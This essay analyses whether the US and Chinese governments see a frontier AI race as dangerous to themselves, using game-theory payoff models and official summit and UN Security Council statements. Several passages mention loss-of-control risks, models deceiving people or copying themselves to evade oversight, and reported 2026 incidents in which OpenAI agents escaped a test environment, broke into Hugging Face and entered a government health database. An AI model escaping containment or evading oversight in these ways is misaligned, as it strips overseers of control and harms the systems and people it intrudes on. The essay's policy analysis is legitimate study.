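# Do governments see a race to frontier AI as dangerous to themselves? The evidence from official words and actions

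## What a government must believe to play each game

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and those that developers are about to build. Most of the leading developers are American (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) or Chinese (DeepSeek and Alibaba). *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how states might restrain advanced AI, prioritizes diplomacy between the United States and China because they dominate both the technology and world politics.

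A government races when it speeds up frontier AI development, with less caution than it would otherwise take, to lead a rival or catch up with it. It holds back when it slows or limits that development, alone or together with the rival. A government may race because it thinks racing is its best choice whatever the rival does. Or it may prefer that everyone slow down, and race only because it doubts that the rival will. An outside observer sees the same data centres and spending either way. But the two reasons rest on different beliefs about whether a race would hurt the country that runs it, and they call for different remedies. A government tempted to race in any case needs inspections and penalties to keep it in an agreement, while one that races out of mistrust mostly needs reassurance.

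### Four payoffs and three games

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the simplest model of an AI race, two states each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race or hold back. There are four possible outcomes, and theorists use a letter for the value of each to a state. T, for temptation, is what a state gets by racing alone. R, for reward, is what it gets if both hold back. P, for punishment, is what it gets if both race. S, the sucker's payoff, is what it gets by holding back alone. How a state ranks these four payoffs determines which game it is playing.

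In a prisoner's dilemma the order is T > R > P > S. If the rival holds back, the state gets T by racing and R by restraint. If the rival races, the state gets P by racing and S by restraint. Racing is better in both cases, so the state races whatever it expects the rival to do. The rival reasons the same way, and both end up with P although both would have preferred R.

A stag hunt swaps the top two values, so that R > T > P > S. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable of hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while any one of them can slip away and catch a rabbit. A government now does better to hold back if its rival holds back, but still does better to race if its rival races. Joint restraint and a joint race are therefore both stable, meaning neither side gains by changing its own choice alone, and which one results depends on what each side expects the other to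 do. Some writers call this game a trust dilemma or an assurance game.

Deadlock has the order T > P > R > S. A state in deadlock prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint. Even the best verification will not persuade it to negotiate, because an agreement would replace the race with an outcome it likes less.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows which beliefs move a state from one game to another. Suppose a government values winning at 100, joint restraint at 60, losing at −50, and a disaster that ruins both countries at −300. Let d be the chance of disaster if one state races alone and e the chance if both race. When both race, each wins half the time.

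- Racing alone wins unless disaster strikes, so T = 100(1 − d) − 300d = 100 − 400d.
- Joint restraint carries no risk of disaster in this example, so R = 60.
- In a race between both, the average of winning and losing is 25, so P = 25(1 − e) − 300e = 25 − 325e.
- A state that holds back alone loses, and it shares in any disaster the rival causes, so S = −50(1 − d) − 300d = −50 − 250d.

| d | e | T | R | P | S | Game |
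|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 80 | 60 | −7.5 | −62.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 30% | 20 | 60 | −72.5 | −100 | Stag hunt |
| 20% | 40% | 20 | 60 | −105 | −100 | Holding back is best in every case |

The government in the top row believes that if both sides race, it has a one in ten chance of being ruined, and it still races. A government can therefore believe in catastrophic risk and still be in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as the risk is small relative to the prize. It no longer gains by racing alone once d reaches 10%, where T falls to 60. The 10% is the extra value of winning over joint restraint (40) divided by the difference in value between winning and disaster (400).

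The value of losing is not part of that sum, so fear of defeat, however strong, does not turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with a similar model in which joint restraint is worth zero. In that model, the temptation disappears at a 10% chance of disaster if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, but only at 50% if the two are equal in size.

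The worse it is to lose the race, the more trust a stag hunt requires. With d = 20% and e = 30%, a state that holds back does 40 better than by racing if the rival also holds back, and 27.5 worse if the rival races. It should hold back if it puts the chance of the rival's restraint above 27.5 in 67.5, or about 41%. If the value of losing is −150 instead of −50, the necessary confidence rises to 64%. If it stays at −50 but the risks fall to d = 12% and e = 15%, just past the threshold, the necessary confidence is 88%. A government in that last position could sincerely prefer joint restraint and still race for years.

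In the bottom row, the danger of a second racer is so great that joining the race is worse than losing it. With d at 20%, this happens once e passes about 38%. A government that believed this would stop racing whatever its rival did.

Deadlock requires a different change. If a state is sure of winning even when both race, the −50 drops out and P becomes 100 − 400e. At e = 5% that is 80, well above the 60 from joint restraint. Such a state may take disaster quite seriously and still be in deadlock, because it is confident in its lead and considers the risk tolerable. A rival that also expected the leader to win would value the same race at −50 − 250e, or −62.5, and would much prefer restraint, so a contest can be deadlock for the leader but not for the follower. Two governments could also each feel sure of winning, and then neither would want an agreement.

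### Which assumptions drive the published models

Researchers have built many such models, and their conclusions differ mostly because their payoffs include different things. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) arrives at a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can replace people in most or all mental work.) The paper defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. This formula leaves out disaster, so a state that pauses for safety while its rival continues can only lose.

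*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes the risk of catastrophe and still assumes the prisoner's dilemma order of payoffs. It models a pause between a leading and a following country, based on a proposed deal between the United States and China. In the main example, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Risks of 20% and 40% made restraint best in every case in the worked example above, but Gan's payoffs are 3.2 for racing alone, 2.5 for a joint pause, 1.0 for a joint race and 0.6 for pausing alone. The difference comes partly from the 10% risk that remains under a pause, but mostly from the values Gan assigns. Strategic control is worth four times as much as survival without it, and catastrophe wipes out both but adds no further loss. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values for control and survival. Because each side is tempted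 to cheat, the pause needs monitoring, and in the main example it holds only until month 18.9, because growing computing power steadily shortens the time a country has to respond to a secret advance. A joint race remains a stable outcome throughout.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumptions behind the case for racing and conclude that states face a trust dilemma. They grant that superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about their own survival. They argue that a nuclear-armed rival would therefore see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. A system able to defeat the armed forces of great powers could also ruin the state that built it, if that state lost control, and the sudden leap in ability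 that a decisive advantage requires would leave little time to develop controls. Even a controlled system would give a few people at home enough power to end democratic government. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. The whole argument depends on the decisive advantage, so a government that expects AI to bring steady military and economic gains, with no such leap, has little reason to accept either the promise or the danger in this form.

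In other models, the game changes from one type to another at a tipping point. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the American research organisation RAND, locates this point by comparing the gain from accelerating with the harm from a catastrophe, c. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. A cautious state facing a hasty one still comes first with probability x. A state that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore raises its own chance of coming first from one half to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds c, and a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt if c is larger. If A − B is 150 and x is 20%, the tipping point is c = 45.

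In the RAND model, both states suffer the full loss c as soon as either accelerates. Caution therefore does not reduce a state's loss if its rival races, and the model has no case like the bottom row of the table, where restraint is best whatever the rival does. In a second version, states choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Restraint is then easier to sustain when AGI seems distant, provided that caution is reasonably beneficial in the meantime, so governments' beliefs about timing matter as well as their beliefs about danger.

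Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Drawing on expert surveys, they assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner has raced, and they vary the harm from losing control relative to the benefit of a safe win. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they examine, their formulas make a race the only stable outcome when the harm is less than about 1.6 times the benefit. Between 1.6 and roughly 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt. Above that, each side pauses whatever the other does. When the rivals are unequal, there is also a case in which the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

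Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from losing control as an objective quantity and leave differences in national beliefs about it to later work. They also argue that in practice governments act on the harm they perceive, and they read the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the founding of government AI safety institutes as signs that this perceived harm is rising. That inference largely assumes that official declarations are sincere.

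Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar three-part pattern in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms continuously choose their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. At intermediate levels, both racing and pacing are possible, and at high levels, only pacing is. If firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, pacing is harder to sustain because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to competition between the United States and China, though they model profit-seeking firms.

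Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that states would sabotage a rival's AI projects if it made a bid for dominance, and they see this as a form of deterrence resembling nuclear deterrence. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, Root (2026) starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that it ends in mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most growth. New destabilising weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike all make the outcome worse. Cooperation can become possible once Root adds accumulating risks from misuse, proliferation, or AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

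Nearly all of these results depend on how much danger racing poses to the racer. The models produce a race when that danger is absent or small relative to the value of winning, and restraint becomes possible when it is large. None of the models establishes how much danger governments believe they face. A few surveys and exercises have asked lawmakers and officials such questions directly; otherwise the evidence is what governments say and do.

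### Why racing by itself proves little

The most visible evidence is that states are racing, but this barely helps identify which game they are playing. A prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt in which the two sides mistrust each other, and deadlock all produce a race.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how small a difference in belief can separate a government that builds superintelligence from one that refrains. In the example, the United States is about to build it and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control, with human survival at stake. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build the system if the United States refrains, and it considers that outcome equally bad. If the United States cares only about its survival, it will build. If it instead puts the chance that China will build at 5%, it will refrain, even though it fears losing control just as much. A government's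 decision to build therefore doesn't show that it has no fear of losing control.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people playing a race in which they could move safely or take risks for speed. Once one player acted unsafely, the other became more likely to do so. Players' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict who would choose the unsafe option, and raising the maximum private risk from 0.6 to 0.9 made no significant difference. Players in a laboratory are a poor stand-in for a national security council, but the result is a reason not to assume that someone who speeds up likes danger or is unaware of it.

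A government may also not have thought the matter through. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes people who are racing from people in a situation where racing is the best selfish move. She compares the racers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Grace is concerned with what it would be wise to do, but her comparison also shows how cities could act alike while holding different beliefs. One may be sure of treasure, another may suspect soldiers but fear the neighbours' horse more, and a third may be pulling because everyone else is.

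In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the racers' view as a standard prisoner's dilemma (4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race, 0 for restraint alone). They dispute this view because racing raises catastrophic risks and winning may not bring domination. Even so, they accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race. They doubt that any opponent is certain to race, and point out that each side's conduct affects what the other does.

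### Losing, misuse and loss of control

Official warnings about AI can express several different fears, all called "risk". One is the fear of losing, which is that a rival will reach frontier AI first and leave the country militarily inferior, dependent, or perhaps dominated. This fear makes coming second look worse but doesn't make winning look any less valuable. A speech full of alarm about AI may express only this fear, and the alarm is then a reason to move faster.

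Fear of misuse is the fear that actors such as hostile states, criminals or terrorists will deliberately use AI to do harm. Misuse can hurt a leading state as badly as a lagging one, and hasty release of a dangerous model can make it worse. A government can respond by slowing development, but it can also guard models against theft, screen their users, or hurry to build defences. If it expects the attacker to be the rival state, fear of misuse becomes one more reason to stay ahead. Two governments might also work together to keep a technology from terrorists while racing each other as hard as before.

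Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes in ways the operators cannot stop. Leading the race gives no protection, because the leader's own system is the source of the danger, and rushing leaves less time to make that system controllable. This fear raises d and e in the worked example more directly than the other two fears do, so it is the most likely to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

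Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list takeover by misaligned AI, misuse and preventive war as separate catastrophic risks, and observe that rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. Officials may likewise take biological terrorism very seriously and regard loss of control as science fiction. Preventive war resembles loss of control in that it threatens the leader and becomes more likely as the leader speeds up, but a government can fear it without holding any particular belief about how AI systems behave. Abraham and colleagues combine misuse, uncontrolled AI and instability between great powers into a single cost, c. This keeps their model simple, but anyone who reads policy documents the same way will count a warning about hackers as evidence that a government fears loss of control.

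### Four questions for every document

The definitions suggest what to look for in a declaration, a strategy or a speech.

1. Does the speaker name a harm that would hit the speaker's own state even if that state led?
2. Does the speaker hold that haste makes this harm likelier or worse?
3. Would the speaker's state hold back if the rival did?
4. Does the speaker expect the rival to hold back?

The −300 in the worked example represents harm to the leader. Without that harm, racing alone is worth 100, and danger cannot produce a stag hunt. The government must also believe that haste raises the risk, because a danger that caution cannot reduce gives it no selfish reason to be cautious. If a government thinks AI has a 20% chance of ending in disaster no matter how carefully anyone proceeds, joint restraint is worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 300, or −12. Racing alone is worth 20, a joint race −40 and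 restraint alone −100. The order is T > R > P > S, which is again a prisoner's dilemma, even though this government is as frightened as the one in the stag hunt row.

In a stag hunt, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, a government is willing to hold back if its rival does, but documents are easy to misread on this point. A government in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers joint restraint to a joint race, so it would sign a treaty backed by inspectors and a credible threat of retaliation, which is the bargain at the centre of Gan's model. Signing would therefore rule out only deadlock. A demand for verification also fits either game, because a government might want inspectors to deter cheating that would otherwise be advantageous or to confirm that its rival has really stopped. Clearer evidence of a stag hunt would be a government's statement that it would not want to race if it were sure its rival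 was not racing.

General praise of cooperation is even weaker evidence that a government sees the race as dangerous to itself. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, call global AI competition a stag hunt, but mainly because working together would bring commercial gains and prevent mistakes such as escalation through misjudgement. The reward for cooperation in this account is largely prosperity, so a government that accepts it may want open markets, shared models and joint research but have no interest in slowing frontier development. A government that fears for its survival could call for cooperation in the same terms.

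Whether a stag hunt ends in restraint or in a race depends on what a government expects its rival to do. A government may see a harm to itself, blame haste for it, and be willing to stop if its rival stopped. But if it is convinced that the rival will not stop, it behaves just like a government that simply wants to win, and the main way to tell the two apart is by what they say. If a government is silent on any of these four points, that point remains open, since most official documents are not written to set out a government's preferences in full.

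### What the words cost

A government that warns of a shared danger may not believe its own warning. Such warnings are unusually likely to be cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty for the speaker if they are insincere. In every row of the worked example, a state does better when its rival holds back, whether the state itself races (T is above P) or holds back (R is above S). Every government in the table, including one that intends to race at full speed, would therefore gain by persuading its rival that racing is dangerous.

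A costly signal is an action or commitment that a government would be unlikely to make unless it held the belief the action implies. Examples would be stopping a training run or admitting foreign inspectors to data centres. *The Closing Window* recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems have become. Sharing this information would be a real sacrifice for any state that feared the sabotage Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Katzke and Futerman consider public promises to cooperate a relatively weak form of commitment. A state that breaks such a promise loses some credibility, but may think the loss is worth it.

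A sacrifice is evidence of a particular belief only if that belief would help explain it. On 29 September 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, as Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Audits take money and effort, so the accord may well reflect some concern about safety. But it is weak evidence that its sponsors consider haste dangerous, because nobody has to slow down to comply with it.

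An action that requires a sacrifice can also be evidence of some other belief. Babic and Wong recall that in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could export its H200 processors to China in return for a 25% fee on sales, and that critics accused him of selling out national security. A president convinced that coming second would be ruinous would hardly have made that decision, unless he thought that Chinese dependence on American chips was itself a protection. A ban on exports would suggest a real fear of losing, because it sacrifices sales. Neither decision is much evidence of whether a government fears losing control of AI.

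How much a statement reveals about a government's beliefs depends on its audience. At an international summit, ministers are expected to express concern for humanity and risk nothing by doing so. Officials addressing a legislature that is deciding on budgets have reason to stress a rival's progress. Those courting investors have reason to play down danger, so denials can be as weak a form of evidence as warnings. Statements that listeners don't want to hear deserve more weight. For example, a leader who tells the country's own technology companies that their best product could harm the nation risks losing investment and political support. Internal orders also deserve attention, because subordinates act on them. When two governments publish separate accounts of a meeting, known as readouts, a sentence that appears in both has at least been shown to both publics, while one that appears in a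 single readout may record only what that government hoped the other had accepted.

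## The Bletchley Declaration and later multilateral statements

On 1 November 2023 the British government opened a two-day summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed there on a joint declaration. Russia was not among them, and New Zealand joined a year later. In a press release, the UK government (2023) called the declaration a "world-first agreement" on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. People who think governments fear frontier AI, including Roussel and colleagues, tend to cite it.

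### What the governments agreed to

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is mostly about the benefits of AI, the inclusion of poorer countries and the value of working together. The danger of frontier AI takes up one paragraph. The signatories define the frontier as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some narrower systems that could cause harm. They warn that "substantial risks" may come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want.) They attribute these risks partly to the lack of a full understanding of what the models can do. They are particularly worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the spread of disinformation.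 They see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the models' most significant capabilities.

"Deliberate" harm is misuse, while "unintentional" harm includes loss of control but also much else, such as a badly tested medical system giving wrong doses. The earlier phrase about "issues of control" is the declaration's closest reference to AI that its operators cannot stop, and it is mild. The signatories did not rank the two kinds of harm. A government that worried mainly about terrorists getting expert chemistry help from AI could accept the whole paragraph without giving much thought to unintentional harm.

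The Bletchley Declaration commits governments to little. They resolved to cooperate more closely to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, build a shared scientific understanding of them, develop domestic policies that they accepted would differ by country, support a research network, and meet again in 2024. They assigned AI developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their safety plans. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total. The declaration includes no inspections, no limits on what anyone may build, and no deadlines apart from the next meeting.

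The declaration does not mention a race, competition between states, slowing development or military uses. In the one passage on speed, the signatories say that understanding the risks is urgent because of the "rapid and uncertain rate of change of AI" and the acceleration of investment. They do not treat this speed as a reason for developers to slow down, and elsewhere they ask countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation.

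The declaration answers only the first of the four questions to put to any official document, and only in part. Catastrophic unintentional harm could hit the country that built the model, and the signatories call many of the risks "inherently international", but they never state that the leading country would suffer too. They also don't state that haste makes the harm likelier. A reader can only infer that if the danger comes from models nobody understands, building them faster than anyone can study them ought to make it worse. The declaration doesn't indicate whether any signatory would hold back if its rival did, or would expect the rival to hold back.

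### What the signatures are worth

There is a case for taking the wording seriously. Any of the 28 governments could have objected to "catastrophic", or to the clause about control and alignment, which in 2023 still struck many people as science fiction. The United States and China accepted both, although they were already openly competing over AI and neither had much to gain from telling its own investors that the technology might cause a catastrophe. Britain, the host, also followed up with money and staff. A minister told the UK Parliament that Britain had launched the first government AI Safety Institute, which tests models and does research, and that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the field's founders, would lead an international "State of the Science" report on frontier risks.

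However, signing required almost nothing of the governments. The declaration is not binding, and a signatory could comply in full by attending another meeting. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes a "shared consensus" on opportunities and risks, but a consensus text includes only what nobody objected to, which is often much less than what any signatory believes. Signatories also had other reasons to sign. China got to take part in Western governments' discussions of the rules, and Kenya, Rwanda and the Philippines got language on the digital divide. As the worked example showed, even a state set on racing gains by warning its rival.

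Officials in Washington and Beijing are very unlikely to have approved the word "catastrophic" in the Bletchley Declaration without knowing the idea behind it. The declaration is therefore decent evidence that by late 2023 both governments knew of the argument that AI might escape control and did not consider it too absurd to publish. It is poor evidence that the argument influenced their plans.

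### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Later texts sharpened the Bletchley wording once and then dropped it, which suggests that it did not express a settled belief.

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries, including the United States, and of the European Union issued the Seoul Declaration, which lists safety, innovation and inclusivity together as goals. A longer Seoul Ministerial Statement, from ministers of 27 countries and the European Union, describes the danger more specifically than the Bletchley text. Its "severe risks" include models that help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons. They also include models able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission, which amounts to loss of control. The ministers agreed to work on thresholds beyond which such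 risks would be severe without mitigation. The United States signed the statement, but China did not.

Sixteen companies, including most of the large American developers and Zhipu AI of China, made a separate promise at Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company undertook to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. On paper, that is a promise to stop regardless of what competitors do, which goes further than anything the governments offered, although each company sets its own thresholds.

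France hosted the third meeting in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair, and renamed it the AI Action Summit. About sixty signatories, including China and India, endorsed a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul meetings for advancing cooperation on safety, then turned to access, jobs, energy use and market concentration. The specific risk they promised to keep addressing was to the integrity of information, and they no longer mentioned catastrophe.

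The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit statement, for different reasons. A British government spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. By this account, Britain wanted more about danger in the text. The American objection was the opposite, and Vice President JD Vance had set it out in a speech to the summit. He told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building. He warned European governments that heavy regulation could kill the industry, and advised them against partnerships with authoritarian regimes, which he accused of using AI for surveillance and seeking control over other countries' information infrastructure.

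In his speech, Vance expressed a fear of losing and some fear of misuse by hostile states, but he mentioned no harm that the United States would suffer because it was ahead. It would be rash to conclude that the administration had looked at the danger and found none. Vance added that not all safety concerns should be dismissed, and he was speaking to European regulators he wanted to discourage and American companies he wanted to please. His remarks on motives are more telling. He argued that when large established companies ask for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would protect the public or the companies. A government that regards warnings as lobbying has a reason to ignore them however loud they get, which is different from weighing the risk and accepting it.

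India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Nearly ninety countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States, China and Britain. The declaration is voluntary and mostly about access to computing, skills, science and economic growth. Its passages on security and trust contain nothing like the Bletchley sentence. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI, so the United States evidently saw no conflict between that position and signing the declaration.

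| Summit | United States | China | Britain | Strongest wording on danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | "Severe risks", including models that evade oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Refused | Risks to the integrity of information |
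| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | General language on security and trust |

Since Bletchley, the United States and China have signed the same summit declaration only once, after the organisers had removed any mention of catastrophe. Fading fear is only one possible explanation for the pattern in the table, because the hosts changed as well. France wanted to attract investment and India wanted to speak for developing countries, and each wrote its priorities into the draft. The American government also changed between Seoul and Paris. China signed one strong text, did not sign another and signed two weak ones, which fits no simple account of its beliefs. The signatures mostly reflect who was hosting and who was in office, which is a further reason not to treat those at Bletchley as strong evidence.

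### Who backed the International AI Safety Report

The study that Bengio agreed to lead at Bletchley became the International AI Safety Report. Its first full edition came out in January 2025, ahead of the Paris summit. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of the panel that advised its writers, as did the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The report lists loss of control as one of the risks of general-purpose AI and records that experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

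The second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. More than thirty countries and international organisations backed it, including China, Britain and the European Union, but the United States declined to do so.

Backing of this kind commits a government to little. The government names an expert, the expert comments on drafts, and the report carries a notice that it does not represent any government's views. China's continued participation therefore shows little more than an interest in the subject and a wish to be included. The American withdrawal is slightly more informative, because staying would have been so easy. But an administration that had turned against most international bodies dealing with AI would probably have left whatever the report contained, so the withdrawal does not show what it thought of the science.

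### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the United Nations General Debate in autumn 2026, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Four years earlier, five delegations had raised it. The Secretary-General had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

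Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The session of 23 September 2026, which France called during its month as president, was the first to concentrate on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. That July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. On the day of the meeting, the Australian prime minister disclosed that another OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

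Four outsiders briefed the Council. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, as Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, report. The fullest list of what they wanted comes from Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), by China's state news agency:

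- Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of AI incidents, and secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share newly found threats. He also thought that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could align it, monitor it and keep it safe.
- Amodei asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He wanted states to be able to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, and he proposed common tests for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying incidents that matter to global security.
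- Bengio asked for a shared definition of an AI incident, a common reporting mechanism and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control.
- Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted companies to disclose full records of what their agents do. He considered unequal access to powerful AI a bigger risk than the power itself and objected to science-fiction imagery.

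Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that rival countries had come together before over powerful new technologies and should do so again. Nobody in Xinhua's account asked for a fixed limit on the speed of development, though under Altman's condition, any company that could not produce the required evidence would have to halt.

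Bengio went furthest on the race. Stanciuc quotes him telling the ambassadors that it is "not a law of nature" but the result of choices by the companies. Bengio added that the companies had said they would slow down if they could, and that he thought they could. The companies profess to be in a stag hunt, in which each would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same, but Bengio did not accept that mistrust excused them. No government with a leading AI industry said even that it would slow down if it could.

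### What the member states told the Council

The American and Chinese representatives took opposite sides on governance, and neither spoke of restraint. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Borenstein and Peltz, of the Associated Press, report him as saying that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain the technology with a new global structure. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), Xinhua's Chinese-language report, gives the first half of that statement differently, saying that the rapid advance of the frontier is no reason to pause. In the Associated Press version he rejects worries about control as a ground for slowing down, while in Xinhua's he only makes a point about speed. Both versions rule out a pause, and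 neither includes what he would advise if China stopped. President Trump had set the tone a day earlier in the General Assembly, where he attacked AI oversight as a "globalist scheme", a phrase quoted in the headline of Roytburg (2026), *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) quotes his warning against "digital hegemony" by major powers and his description of AI as "a shared asset for all humanity". He also wanted more open-source cooperation and public oversight of technology companies. The most prominent fear in these reports of his speech is of losing the race and being dominated by the United States.

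Most of the chamber wanted international rules, so Fu's appeal for cooperation pleased his listeners and required no sacrifice from China. Kratsios disappointed allies, including Britain and France, which diplomats seldom do without a reason, so his refusal is probably a more reliable guide to his government's policy. He was also speaking for a president who had just denounced oversight in the same building, and a government's policy does not necessarily show how dangerous it believes AI to be.

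Other governments were more direct about speed. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, argued that AI capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, as 尚 and 谭 report. The Bletchley signatories had not made this link between haste and danger, and France's own summit nineteen months earlier had dropped the subject of catastrophe. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that the technology leaders were right to admit they could not prevent disaster by themselves. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global safety standards.

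Russia's deputy ambassador also put human control of AI first. He then argued that each state should decide on such controls for itself, and that any dialogue should be between governments and be based on consensus. By September 2026 almost every government could endorse "human control", including those that wanted no international body to enforce it.

Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's foreign minister, raised a different objection. In Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he called for human control at every stage of design and development, including over the speed and nature of future capabilities, and for measures to keep AI out of the arms race. He also warned that efforts to pace frontier development could turn into gatekeeping. If a few states set the pace and restricted others, he argued, existing divides would widen and a safety agenda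 could become a strategy of "technological exclusion". Because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, he said, decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". Dar pointed out that Pakistan is a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Other developing countries also want a larger part in writing the rules, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters dispatch in Dunya News.

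### Fear among states that are not racing

Together, these speeches contain more open alarm about frontier AI than any summit text since Seoul. Most of it came from governments that have no frontier programme to slow down, so their incentives differ from those of governments that do.

In the top row of the worked example, a government races despite a 10% chance of disaster if both sides do. Suppose a third country has the same beliefs about the risk but cannot win, so it gets none of the 100 points for winning. It does not care which of the two leaders comes first, values any outcome without a disaster at zero, and loses 300 points in a disaster, like everyone else. Its expected loss is 30 points (10% of 300) if the leaders race and zero if they show restraint. This country will call for a slowdown at any level of risk above zero. The racing government will refuse, even though it agrees with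 the third country about every probability. Barrot's alarm and Kratsios's refusal therefore do not show whether the two governments agree about how dangerous AI is.

Pakistan's speech adds a concern that this calculation omits. A country outside the race may hope to benefit from AI, and a pause on terms set by the race's leaders could lock in its disadvantage or cut off its supply of chips and models. Dar's two demands, control over the pace and no exclusion, are consistent because both the race and a pause could harm such a country. They also suggest that these states might oppose a deal between Washington and Beijing alone, even if they welcomed the lower risk.

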